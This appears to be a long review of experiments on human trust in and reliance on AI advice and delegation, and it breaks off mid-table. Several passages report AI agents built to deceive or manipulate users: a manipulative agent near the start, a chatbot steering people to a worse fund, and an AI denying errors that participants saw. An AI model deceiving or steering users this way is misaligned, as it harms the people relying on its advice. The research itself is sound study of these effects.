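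The warned participants kept some trust in the agent. Their average rating of its intentions was only slightly below the middle of the scale, and they went along with the conversation without resistance in about 40% of their messages. Their intention to follow its advice fell moderately, from 4.24 to 3.23.

At the end, the researchers told both groups what the agent had been doing and repeated four questions about AI assistants in general that participants had answered at the start.

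| AI assistants in general | Without warnings, before and after | With warnings, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Give useful, competent advice | 5.26 → 5.04 | 5.22 → 4.84 |
| Have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 | 4.61 → 4.18 |
| Are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |
| Participant would act on advice without checking | 3.29 → 2.99 | 3.47 → 3.07 |

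Every rating fell, and every drop was significant except the one from 4.60 to 4.54. One bad agent therefore seems to have made people think somewhat less of AI assistants in general. The general ratings fell by at most 0.57 points, while the warnings lowered ratings of the agent itself by 1 to 1.8 points. This difference is reasonable, because an agent that researchers built to deceive people is weak evidence about the products people use at home.

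Smith and colleagues conclude that talking to a manipulative agent lowered participants' trust in AI generally. But no group talked to an honest agent, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being manipulated from the effect of spending half an hour answering questions about whether AI can be trusted. Participants also gave their final ratings just after the researchers had explained the deception, when lower ratings were to be expected.

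### What a short chat cannot test

The six-country experiment is the best evidence that trust can resist a brief change in an AI's manner, but its conditions were mild. Participants chatted by text about everyday things and did not need to judge whether the chatbot was right. Someone who is ill, short of money or lonely may respond differently to a chatbot that seems to care. A voice or a body could also have a stronger effect than text.

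All four versions used the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, which is sociable even without special instructions. This setup therefore compared a somewhat humanlike chatbot with a slightly more humanlike one, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call a conservative test. The experiment does not show what would happen if people compared a modern chatbot with a machine that had no social manner.

There are smaller concerns too. The researchers excluded 1,212 people, a third of participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and inattentive people may respond differently to superficial cues. They wrote their analysis plan in advance but never formally registered it because of an upload problem. All four authors did the work at Google, which sells chatbots, though they state the company had no role in the design or analysis.

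None of these single-sitting experiments measured trust again later. The lower trust in AI that Smith and colleagues found could have disappeared by the next morning or grown as people thought about what had happened. A humanlike manner might also need more than four minutes to change trust. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* gives an early indication that a few days are not enough either. After five days of friendly conversation with an AI, 52 people rated the technology as much more empathic than they did after keeping a journal (d = 0.74), but their trust in AI chatbots was almost the same (d = 0.08).

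## Advice-taking and delegation as measures of reliance

People more often ask an AI for an estimate or a recommendation, or let it do a job for them, than entrust it with money as they do in economic games. Outside those games, researchers therefore measure reliance mainly by how far people shift their judgements towards an AI's advice and whether they let it answer for them.

### Weight of advice

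In a typical advice experiment, participants make an estimate, see some advice and then make a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that they move:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose Ben guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, an AI advises 140 and he settles on 120. His estimate rose by 20, half the gap of 40 between his guess and the advice, so the weight on the advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if he had ignored the AI and 1 if he had adopted its number.

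The measure fails when the AI agrees with the person. If the AI had also guessed 100, the formula would divide by zero, even though the agreement might have made Ben much more confident. The measure also gives strange values when the advice is close to the first estimate. Someone who goes from 138 to 142 after advice of 140 has a weight of 2. Averages can mislead, because a group average of 0.5 may mean that everyone moved halfway towards the AI's advice, or that half the group copied it and the other half ignored it.

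People can also move towards advice without trusting the adviser. Any number on the screen may pull their estimate towards it, or the AI may give an argument they can check for themselves. Everett and colleagues point out that researchers often call this kind of updating persuasion rather than trust. The weight people give to advice also depends on what it recommends. In an investment experiment for Roberts's master's thesis, 384 participants gave more weight to advice presented as human, but only when it told them to invest less than they had planned.

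Giving little weight to an AI's advice does not necessarily show distrust of AI. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes research in which people adapted how they used advice but still used it less than they could have. To test whether people discount advice because it comes from AI, experimenters have to present the same advice labelled as coming from a human.

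### The choice to delegate

In a delegation experiment, the participant either answers a question or lets the AI answer it, and earns money if the answer is right. Delegation is closer than advice-taking to how people use AI agents, because someone who delegates no longer decides the outcome.

Suppose Anna thinks she has a 70% chance of answering correctly and the AI has a 75% chance. If she only wants the right answer, she delegates. Ben also puts the AI at 75% but puts himself at 80%, so he answers the question himself. They trust the AI's ability equally but behave differently because Ben has more confidence in himself.

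Other motives can enter too. If a is the chance that the AI is right, q the person's own chance, k what keeping control is worth to them and b what it is worth to have someone or something else to blame, all in percentage points, the person delegates when

$$a + b > q + k$$

Only *a* describes confidence in the AI's performance. If keeping control is worth 8 points to Anna and blame does not matter to her, she will delegate only to an AI that she thinks is right more than 78% of the time. If she thinks it is right 75% of the time, she will refuse, which would look like distrust to an experimenter who recorded only her choice. As in the binary trust game, the choice does not show how close the decision was. It also does not show whether the person would have checked the AI's answer if the experiment had allowed it.

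### Why more reliance can be worse

How much weight Ben should give the AI depends on how accurate both of them are. If neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the weight that makes his final estimates most accurate is

$$w^{*} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{Ben}}^{2}}{\sigma_{\text{Ben}}^{2} + \sigma_{\text{AI}}^{2}}$$

where σ is the typical size of each one's error. If they are equally good, he should meet the AI halfway. The table shows the typical error of his final estimate if his own guesses are typically off by 20 sweets.

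| Weight Ben gives the advice | AI typically off by 10 | AI typically off by 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.2 | 16.1 | 17.9 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 22.4 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 32.2 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 40.0 |

A weight of 0.5 is too low for the good AI, and with the bad AI it leaves Ben worse off than ignoring the advice would. He would still benefit from giving the bad AI's advice some weight, because its errors partly cancel his.

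Real advice can do the same kind of harm. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund, and lowered it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's product and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but less effectively.

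People in this experiment relied heavily on the chatbot whether it helped or harmed them. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes a similar pattern in research on reasoning. People who adopted an AI's answers became more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong.

People can follow an AI at the same overall rate but differ in how well they tell good advice from bad. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 questions, and Anna and Ben each follow it on 80. Anna follows all the right answers and none of the wrong ones, while Ben follows 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. To detect this difference, researchers have to measure separately how often people follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice.

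### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Two papers shaped much of this research and seemed to contradict each other. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, with money depending on the choice. People who had seen the model make mistakes tended to avoid it, even though it was more accurate than the human. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore measured the weight of advice, which is how far people move their estimates towards advice they receive. Participants estimated things such as a person's weight from a photograph, and moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people.

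The experiments also differed in design. Dietvorst and colleagues gave people an all-or-nothing choice, often after they had watched the model err. In the experiments by Logg and colleagues, people had usually seen no errors and could follow the advice as much or as little as they liked. Logg and colleagues also found that appreciation weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among professionals who made forecasts for a living, who relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result.

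Most researchers now think that aversion and appreciation both occur, under different conditions. *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) associates appreciation with tasks that seem objective and algorithms that seem competent. Irlenbusch reaches a similar view. Some people also refuse algorithms on principle, so low trust is only one possible cause of the behaviour called "algorithm aversion".

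### What people say and what they do

The broadest evidence that people's stated trust can differ from their behaviour comes from *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a cross-cultural experiment that Everett and colleagues cite. Its 6,896 participants, an average of about 575 in each of 12 countries, said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their judgements about as much after advice from either.

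The gap in trust was larger for utilitarian advice, which accepts harm to some people for a greater total benefit, than for deontological advice, which keeps to rules such as not harming anyone. People also moved towards the AI's advice more when it was deontological. So the source of the advice affected stated trust and behaviour differently, but the type of advice affected them similarly. In a doctoral thesis, Wolff likewise found that utilitarian advice had little effect and that AI and human advisers were about equally persuasive.

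*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) examined what makes moral advice from AI persuasive. In the first study, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but the models persuaded them just as much about everyday moral dilemmas. In the second, participants talked to a real language model, and neither its past performance nor how trustworthy they judged it affected how much it persuaded them. In the third, the model gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons, though absurd ones may have made the advice less persuasive.

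Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each response by whether it seems good enough. If so, the weight of advice in such experiments reflects people's judgment of the individual answer more than their trust in the adviser. Reliance would also be hard to predict from a questionnaire about AI.

People lose nothing by changing a moral judgement on a questionnaire, so experiments with money are a useful check. The psychologists Musso and Kappes (2023) asked people whether they would rather have financial advice from a human or an AI, and then had them play an investment game for real money. Participants made a preliminary investment, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could then change the amount. The first experiment had 138 participants and 32 rounds, and the second had 578 participants and 26 rounds. A third followed, and *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov,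 2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of more than 1,250 participants for all three. Most had said they preferred a human, but they used both kinds of advice to about the same degree. In the experiment that measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human adviser but no less likely to follow the AI's advice.

One explanation is that the two measures involve different comparisons. A question about preference compares the AI with a human. Someone who has already been assigned an AI adviser can only use its advice or do without, and can consistently think that AI advice is worse than human advice but better than none. Kappes suggests another explanation, that people may dislike the technology for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular piece of advice is useful.

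Most people would rather not take ethical advice from a computer, according to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* But in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) showed 187 participants, including scholars and clergy, answers to dilemmas from a *New York Times* column. The participants rated GPT-4's answers about as useful as the columnist's, and 57% preferred the AI's when they had to choose.

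Preferences can also vary while behaviour stays the same. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes two studies in which people preferred human experts to AI more strongly in health care than in finance, but updated their judgements similarly in response to AI in both fields.

The gap between attitudes and behaviour is not universal. In four paid experiments with 3,600 Americans, *Man vs. Machine* (Stradi and Verdickt, 2024) found that people changed their investment expectations less when an analyst's forecast incorporated AI, because they considered it less credible. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* also reports that people with more trust in an AI adviser use its advice more. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2024) reports that even in the first two experiments by Musso and Kappes, people with strong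 preferences made better use of advice from the source they preferred.

Sample size may explain part of the disagreement. If Musso and Kappes split their 578 participants evenly, their second experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations and would often have missed a smaller one. Most of these results are therefore compatible with a modest reluctance to use AI advice. However, these results count against the idea that people who say they distrust AI are protected from its influence.

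Stated trust can also seem to exceed reliance. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants gave ChatGPT higher trust ratings than human advisers, but donations did not differ significantly.

### The wish to stay in control

People may refuse to delegate to an AI because they dislike delegating to anyone. Owens, Grossman and Fackler tested this with human partners in *The Control Premium* (2014). Participants could bet either on themselves or on their partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and they separately estimated how likely each was to be right. To maximize their expected earnings by their own estimates, they should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings to keep control.

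If people also underuse human partners they believe are better than themselves, refusing an AI is weak evidence of distrust in machines. In the formula above, k would be greater than zero for both human and AI partners. This general reluctance to rely on a partner would also fit the finding by Logg and colleagues that algorithm appreciation weakened when the alternative to the algorithm was the participant's own estimate.

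A second paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), gives more direct evidence about algorithms. People were considerably more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the experimenters allowed only small changes. Small changes could not have improved the forecasts much, so people probably valued having a say. (Some may still have overestimated how much good their adjustments would do.)

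People can prefer human advice even when it gives them no more control. In an experiment in *Robo-investment aversion*, 57.3% of participants chose human over computer advice about stocks, although they had read that the two performed similarly overall and would have the same amount of control either way. Human involvement can also have an emotional appeal of its own. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment with customers of a European savings bank, found that customers benefited from having a human involved in an AI-based advice service, largely because this made the advice more appealing.

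An experiment needs at least two comparisons to separate a wish for control from distrust of machines. One compares participants' reliance on themselves with their reliance on an AI, and the other replaces the AI with a human known to be just as accurate. If participants are equally reluctant to rely on the AI and the human, distrust of machines does not explain their reluctance.

### Delegating to avoid blame or embarrassment

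Some people delegate to avoid responsibility for what happens. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so participants could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and about 95% of them were honest. Others set a machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them ask for profit without telling the machine to lie. Only 12% to 16% of them were honest.

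Participants who set the goal to profit expected the machine to do something useful for them, which is a kind of performance trust. But they hardly needed to think it was honest. A high rate of delegation here would be a poor sign of moral trust, since the machine's appeal was that it would do what they were reluctant to do themselves.

Everett and colleagues cite related evidence from simulated military and flying tasks. People felt less responsible for decisions about drone strikes when an AI assisted them. In simulated flights, people with automated recommendations made more errors than people without them, by acting when they should not have and by failing to act. Everett and colleagues suggest that these people felt less accountable, but they may simply have stopped paying attention to the instruments.

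Fear of blame can also have the opposite effect. A doctor may have to justify overruling an accurate AI, or following one into an unusual mistake. Irlenbusch lists shifting blame onto an AI and rejecting it defensively as ways accountability can distort reliance. In the formula, b can therefore be negative, depending on which choice would be easier to defend afterwards.

Embarrassment can similarly affect people's choice of adviser. An MIT Sloan article describes three experiments in which So, Sussman and Yang presented human and AI advisers as about equally competent. Most people preferred the human and were willing to pay more for one, but the preference reversed when getting help meant revealing something embarrassing. Someone may tell a chatbot about a gambling debt just because they don't want a financial adviser to know, even if they trust the chatbot no more than the adviser.

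### What delegation reveals about trust

Delegating a task to an AI is good evidence of reliance, because the person's result then depends on how well the AI performs. But the decision shows only that this person had stronger reasons to hand over this task than to keep it. To infer trust, researchers have to measure or hold constant the person's confidence in themselves, their desire for control, and who would be blamed for a failure.

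Asking for beliefs directly is the simplest improvement, and some researchers now record both beliefs and delegation as people move between tasks. Before offering any choice of source, Herold and colleagues showed 900 people the same 24 sequences of eight successes and failures, attributed to an AI, a human forecaster or dice, and asked whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. A better record raised expectations most when it was attributed to a human and least when it was attributed to dice, with AI in between. Participants then heard that they had done well or badly, and chose between AI and human predictions for a final round. The feedback had about the same effect on this choice whether they had been judging an AI or a human. The final choice alone would not have revealed that an AI's record changed people's expectations less than the same record attributed to a human.

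Changes in how often a user delegates to an AI are often better evidence about trust than the rate itself. If a user delegates more after seeing the AI succeed, and their self-confidence, wish for control and concern about blame haven't changed, they probably trust the AI more. A steady rate is harder to interpret, because a user may keep delegating out of habit or because the work is dull, long after losing confidence in the AI. Outside the laboratory, users also have options that delegation experiments usually leave out, such as letting an agent work but approving each step.

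## What errors do to trust and how far it recovers

Every AI system makes mistakes, so how long people trust one depends partly on how they react when it fails. To study this, experimenters control when an AI gives bad advice, usually by using a script in place of a real AI. In the standard design, the advice is mostly right at first, then mostly wrong, then mostly right again. At each step, the researchers record how much participants say they trust the AI, how often they follow it, or both.

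People who only partly regain their trust may be judging the AI fairly. Suppose it answers 8 of the first 10 questions correctly, 2 of the next 10 and 8 of the last 10. Someone who counts right answers would put its accuracy at 80% after the first phase, 50% after the second and 60% at the end. They would regain only a third of the trust they had lost. Returning to 80% would mean ignoring the bad phase, which makes sense only if they have reason to think somebody has fixed the AI.

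### Ratings and behaviour after a run of bad advice

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports four experiments from Paderborn University in Germany with 131 people in total. Participants sorted abstract shapes into two categories or judged whether images were real or AI-generated. They did this first alone, then with advice in a later session. The advice was about 90% accurate for the first 72 trials, fell to 75%, 60% and then 45% over three blocks of 24 trials, and returned to 90% for the last 72.

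Ratings of trust hardly changed after the drop to 75%. By the end of the bad phase, participants trusted the AI less and distrusted it more, and neither rating moved back significantly once the advice improved. Peters and Scharlau describe this fall in trust in their results, discussion and conclusion, and Peters repeats it in Paderborn University's *AI study shows*, but in their abstract they write that trust rose as the advice got worse. Some doubt remains because their regression table lists the change in trust as +0.17 without explaining the plus sign. They also measured trust with only one question.

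Participants' performance recovered completely. The researchers measured it with d′, which shows how well someone can tell two categories apart and is 0 for a person who guesses. For someone who does not favour either category, the averages correspond roughly to these shares of correct answers:

| Phase | Average d′ | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 0.95 | 68% |
| Advice 90% right | 2.0 | 84% |
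| Advice 75%, 60%, then 45% right | 1.3 to 1.4 | 75% |
| Advice 90% right again | 2.0 | 84% |

If people had stopped following the AI after the bad phase, their final performance should have fallen towards the level they had reached alone. They also reported using the advice as much at the end as at the beginning. As in several of the advice experiments, people's stated trust did not match their behaviour. Continuing to follow the AI was sensible because it was still more accurate than they were, even though they trusted it less.

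### Whether early or late errors do more harm

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, had 208 people evaluate 14 legal cases before and after receiving advice from an algorithm. Trust fell after an error, whether early or late, and soon recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after an early error, and it recovered too. Kahr and colleagues suggest that a good record makes people more tolerant of an occasional mistake, which the Beta-Binomial model also predicts. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, a summary of a research project, also describes early errors as more damaging.

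Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found that late errors damaged trust more. Their 364 participants watched an AI classify 14 images, either as security risks for the military or as harmful to children on social media. The AI made at most one mistake, a false alarm, which came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Participants rated their trust once, after the last image, on a scale from 1 to 5. Average trust was 2.72 after a severe error at the end and 3.35 after a mild one.

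This is weaker evidence about timing than it seems. In the military setting, trust was significantly lower after a severe error at the end than after mild errors or no error. But Freel and colleagues do not list a significant difference between a severe error at the end and one at the beginning, which is the most direct test of timing. In the social media setting, they found no significant differences and conclude that people there were more forgiving. Yet trust there was 0.55 points lower after a severe error at the end than after no error. With only about 23 people in each of the 16 groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

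The two studies may not conflict, because they measured trust at different times. In Freel and colleagues' experiment, people who saw an error in the first image then saw 13 correct classifications before they rated the AI, while those who saw an error in the last image rated it straight away. An early error can therefore cause a larger immediate drop in trust, while a late one leaves trust lower at the end of the session. In an experiment described by the Berlin University Alliance, people rated an AI as more trustworthy if its error had come early, which fits this explanation. The timing made no significant difference to how much they followed its advice.

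The timing of measurement may not explain everything. Freel and colleagues cite one robot study in which failures at the end of a task damaged trust most, and another in which severe errors at the beginning did. The stakes and the seriousness of the error probably matter too. Reviews cited by Biswas and colleagues conclude that researchers have no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions, which makes such results hard to compare.

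### First impressions over several days

Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues studied how the order of good and bad experiences with an AI affects trust over several days in *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (2021). They had 201 people search for housing on a mock website in three sessions, each two days apart. Each session had two searches, and participants could ask an AI to suggest a home that met all the requirements. The AI's suggestions were either both right or both wrong within a session. Eight groups covered every order of good and bad sessions, and participants rated their trust after each session.

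People who had one good session reported more trust on average if it came first than if it came last. With two good sessions, the order made no significant difference. When two good sessions followed a bad first one, trust rose after each good session.

Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions are highly influential. But they compared the groups by average trust over all three sessions, and an early good session raises that average more than a late one, even if people give it no special weight. Suppose trust starts at 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, and each good session moves it halfway towards 6 and each bad one halfway towards 2. Trust would then average 3.75 if one good session came before two bad ones, and 3.25 if it came after them.

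| Order of sessions | Trust after session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, bad, bad | 5.00 | 3.50 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| Bad, good, bad | 3.00 | 4.50 | 3.25 | 3.58 |
| Bad, bad, good | 3.00 | 2.50 | 4.25 | 3.25 |

The person whose good session comes first has the highest average trust rating because that session also raises every later rating. But that person ends with the least trust. To show that first impressions last, researchers would have to compare the groups' final ratings after an equal number of good sessions.

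### Apologies, denials, promises and updates

After an AI makes an error, its developer can improve it, give users a message about the error, or do both. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, tested how such a message affects trust when the AI also improves. They had 150 people identify shapes and another 150 identify animals with an AI that was 80% accurate, then 20%, then 80% again. After the 20% phase, average trust on a seven-point scale had fallen from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals.

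Before the last phase, four of the five groups in each task each read a different message from the AI: an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better, or an announcement of an update to its underlying model. The fifth group read no message. The table compares final trust in each of the four groups with final trust in the fifth, after adjusting for earlier trust. The figures are derived from the differences between groups that Pareek and colleagues report.

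| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

Without a message, trust recovered only partly. People who read about an update ended up trusting the AI more than they had before the errors, although it was no more accurate than at the start. Pareek and colleagues also call the apology effective, but the denial was the only condition it significantly outperformed. The evidence that an apology works better than no message is weak, since each group had 30 people per task.

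Participants' comments help to explain the differences. Some thought the AI regretted its mistakes, while others objected to its apology because it has no feelings. One person trusted it again after the apology but lost that trust when it failed to recognise a cow. Some found its promises insincere, and several found its denial deceptive because they had seen the errors themselves. The AI was equally accurate in every group, but people trusted it less after a denial than after an apology, which is more evidence that they don't treat an AI merely as a tool like a scale.

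None of the messages explained what had gone wrong, so the experiment did not test the effect of an explanation. Pareek and colleagues suggest that the update message worked partly because it implied a cause, a faulty model that had been replaced. News of an update also gives people a reason to disregard the AI's earlier performance. But a company can announce an update without fixing anything. No group continued to get bad advice after reading about an update, so the experiment does not show how long such an announcement would sustain trust.

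People also used errors they could recognise to judge answers they could not check. Half the images showed familiar things, such as a rectangle or a horse, and the other half showed invented shapes or obscure animals. Participants' odds of accepting the AI's answer about an unfamiliar image were about 1.6 times as high if it had just identified a familiar one correctly. Judging the AI this way is sensible if it is about equally accurate on both kinds of image, but would mislead people about an AI that fails at easy questions and is excellent at hard ones.

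The ranking of messages may not hold elsewhere. PNNL (2025), a US government laboratory, describes an experiment in which people rated a language model's answers to trivia questions, and three ways of responding to an error worked equally well. People's trust dropped immediately after an error and recovered far more slowly than their ratings of the answers' reliability.

### Warnings and introductions

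Developers can also prepare people for errors. Peters and Scharlau told half their participants to use the AI's advice but remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. They told the others that the AI performed well, might still make some errors and was worth using. d′ improved over working alone by 0.85 in the cautioned group and 0.89 in the other, a difference within the margin of error. Cautioned participants benefited slightly less from correct advice, and the warning did not reliably protect them from wrong advice. They did better than the other group in only one of the four experiments.

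Peters and Scharlau write in the abstract that the warning made performance worse, but in the discussion they report no change with a small tendency in that direction, which is a fairer description. Both groups knew that the AI could make errors, so the experiment compares a strong warning with a mild one rather than with no warning. Participants received the instructions only at the start. Peters and Scharlau cite another study in which a disclaimer reduced overreliance on a chatbot, perhaps because it stayed visible throughout the conversation.

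An AI's errors can do lasting harm without reducing trust if people don't notice them. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had received wrong advice about a particular type of image kept making more errors on it after the AI was gone. Warning people that the AI can be wrong may help more at that later stage than while they are looking at the advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a similar task with patterns of dark and light cells, done first with AI advice and then without it. In the first phase, people misclassified 32% of the patterns on which the AI was wrong if they had been warned, and 35% if they had not. In the second phase, the figures were 15% and 24%. People who never had AI advice misclassified 4% in the first phase and 6% in the second.

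In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) varied how they introduced 418 British participants to an AI that looks for skin cancer. One group saw no examples of its predictions, a second saw confident ones, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating or blurring a photograph could change the AI's prediction. Everyone then rated the AI's predictions in 15 cases.

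Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference to trust or calibration. Compared with seeing no examples, learning about the AI's weakness affected ratings of individual cases, but inconsistently. It made no significant difference to trust in the system as a whole once the researchers adjusted for earlier differences between the groups.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction, but the difference was large only for calibration, which they measure as the distance between people's ratings and the AI's performance. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases. The set explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, and the introduction about 3%. Because the AI's performance differed between sets, this distance would differ too, even if everyone gave exactly the same ratings. For trust in individual predictions,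 the set and the introduction explained similar shares of the variation, 6.4% and 5.4%.

Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either. Participants never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. In the Paderborn task, people could at least notice when the AI contradicted what they could see for themselves.

### Whether people lose trust faster than they gain it

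Psychologists have long described trust as easy to lose and hard to gain, a pattern they call the asymmetry principle. Peters and Scharlau think their trust ratings fit it. But trust can fall quickly and return slowly even if people react equally to good and bad surprises, because an error by a reliable system is a much bigger surprise than a success.

Suppose Anna expects her agent to get 90% of bookings right, and after each booking she moves that expectation a tenth of the way toward 100% if the booking was right, or toward 0% if it was wrong. One error lowers it from 90% to 81%. The next success raises it by only 1.9 percentage points, and she needs about six successes in a row to get back to 90%. If she had started at 50%, one error would lower her expectation by 5 points and one success would raise it by the same amount.

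To show a real asymmetry, researchers therefore have to compare good and bad surprises of the same size. The experiments that gave people good, then bad, then good advice don't do this. In the repeated trust game by Hang, Ling and Liu, people reacted symmetrically to gains and losses, which is evidence against a general asymmetry. Kahr and colleagues found that trust recovered quickly, which also suggests that lost trust need not be especially hard to regain. The slow recovery in the trivia experiment suggests the opposite, but a single error there may have been a large surprise.

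### Whether recovery within an hour predicts later trust

Most of these experiments are too short to answer this. Participants in the study by Pareek and colleagues typically finished in 14 minutes. Some of the initial differences in trust between people lasted through the study. If two people trusted the AI equally after the bad phase, the one who had trusted it one point more before the errors trusted it about half a point more at the end. This could reflect a lasting opinion of the AI, or just a habit of choosing high or low numbers on questionnaires.

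The housing study is better evidence because recovery took place over four days and people could ignore the AI, as they can in everyday life. When the AI gave only bad suggestions, the share of people who consulted it fell from 54% in the first search to 29% in the last. When a bad first session was followed by two good ones, the share rose from 54% to 69%. Enough people therefore consulted the AI again after the bad session to notice that it had improved.

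However, participants in the housing study earned a bonus for coming back, and 17% still dropped out after the first session. The trust ratings also exclude 26 people who never used the AI. Since people who give up on an AI don't see it improve, these ratings may overstate recovery.

Participants could also catch errors easily by checking a suggested home against the requirements before submitting it. Those who looked at a suggestion submitted it 62% of the time when it was right but only 15% when it was wrong. A user who discovers that an agent has already sent the wrong contract to a client may be much slower to use that agent again.

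## Experiments that compare domains or move people between tasks

In most experiments on errors, people use an AI for only one kind of task. A general-purpose assistant does many kinds, so a mistake in one could reduce users' trust in it for the others, or users could judge it separately in each. Some researchers compare how much people trust AI in different domains, such as medicine and dating. Others move the same person between tasks to measure how much trust carries over from one to the next.

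### Factual and personal questions

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, asked 102 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university whether they would turn to an AI, such as ChatGPT, or a human for guidance in 30 imagined situations. Some situations called for facts, and others concerned social matters. Students answered by moving a slider between the AI and the human, and the software recorded how long they took.

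The researchers analysed the choices and response times with a drift diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick decisions between two options. In this model, a person gathers evidence bit by bit until the total reaches one of two limits, and then chooses the option on that side. Over a short time dt, the total x changes by

$$dx = v\,dt + dW$$

where dW is random noise and v is the drift rate, the speed and direction in which evidence builds towards a choice. A negative drift rate here leads towards the AI and a positive one towards the human. The further it is from zero, the faster and more consistent the choices. The model also estimates how far apart the limits are, which reflects caution, and where the total starts, which reflects any bias before the evidence comes in.

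The average drift rate was −1.26 for factual questions and 0.70 for social ones. At these rates, the model predicts that a student would pick the AI for more than 90% of factual questions and the human for more than 90% of social ones.

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas conclude that the domains differ in how evidence builds, not in people's initial bias. But their model uses one starting point for all 30 situations, so it could not have shown a different initial bias for each domain. It also assumes that reading and responding take the same time, about 2.4 seconds, for every question. If the factual questions were shorter, faster reading would inflate the model's estimate of how strong the evidence was. The reversal between domains is better supported than this explanation. The AI always appeared on the left, which might have led students to choose it more often, but this cannot explain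 why they preferred the AI for facts and the human for social matters.

The researchers also suggest that people are less vigilant about AI when they want facts. But the students never saw any answers, so the experiment does not show how critically they would have read them.

*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) is a smaller study in which 55 students chose between an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult and a priest. Students mostly chose the chatbot for factual questions, such as when the light bulb was invented, and humans for social and moral ones, such as how to handle a wish for revenge. Those who trusted adults, peers and priests less chose the chatbot more often. The researchers call this "deferred trust", meaning that distrust of people leads someone to rely on AI instead. But students had to choose one of the five,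 so anyone who ruled out the humans had to pick a machine, and their choices therefore do not show that distrusting people made them trust AI more.

### Insurance, medicine and relationships

People can prefer a human to an AI and still trust the AI, so it is useful to measure trust without making them choose between the two. *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* (Guidi, Reina and colleagues, 2025) asked each of 280 Italian participants to imagine using AI for insurance, medicine and personal relationships, and to rate the AI systems. On average, people trusted AI most for insurance, somewhat less for medicine and least for relationships.

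For insurance and relationships, people also trusted systems that make recommendations more than systems that generate content, but the difference was not significant for medicine. Reading about AI's history or technical abilities beforehand did not significantly change trust compared with reading a recipe for tiramisu.

*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,491 members of a nationally representative US panel in March and April 2024. Half of them read three short news texts about AI, and the other half read three about scientific work without AI. After each text, participants rated how much they trusted the advance it described. The table shows how much lower, in standard deviations, trust was among people who had read about AI.

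| Domain | Text about AI | Text without AI | Gap in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
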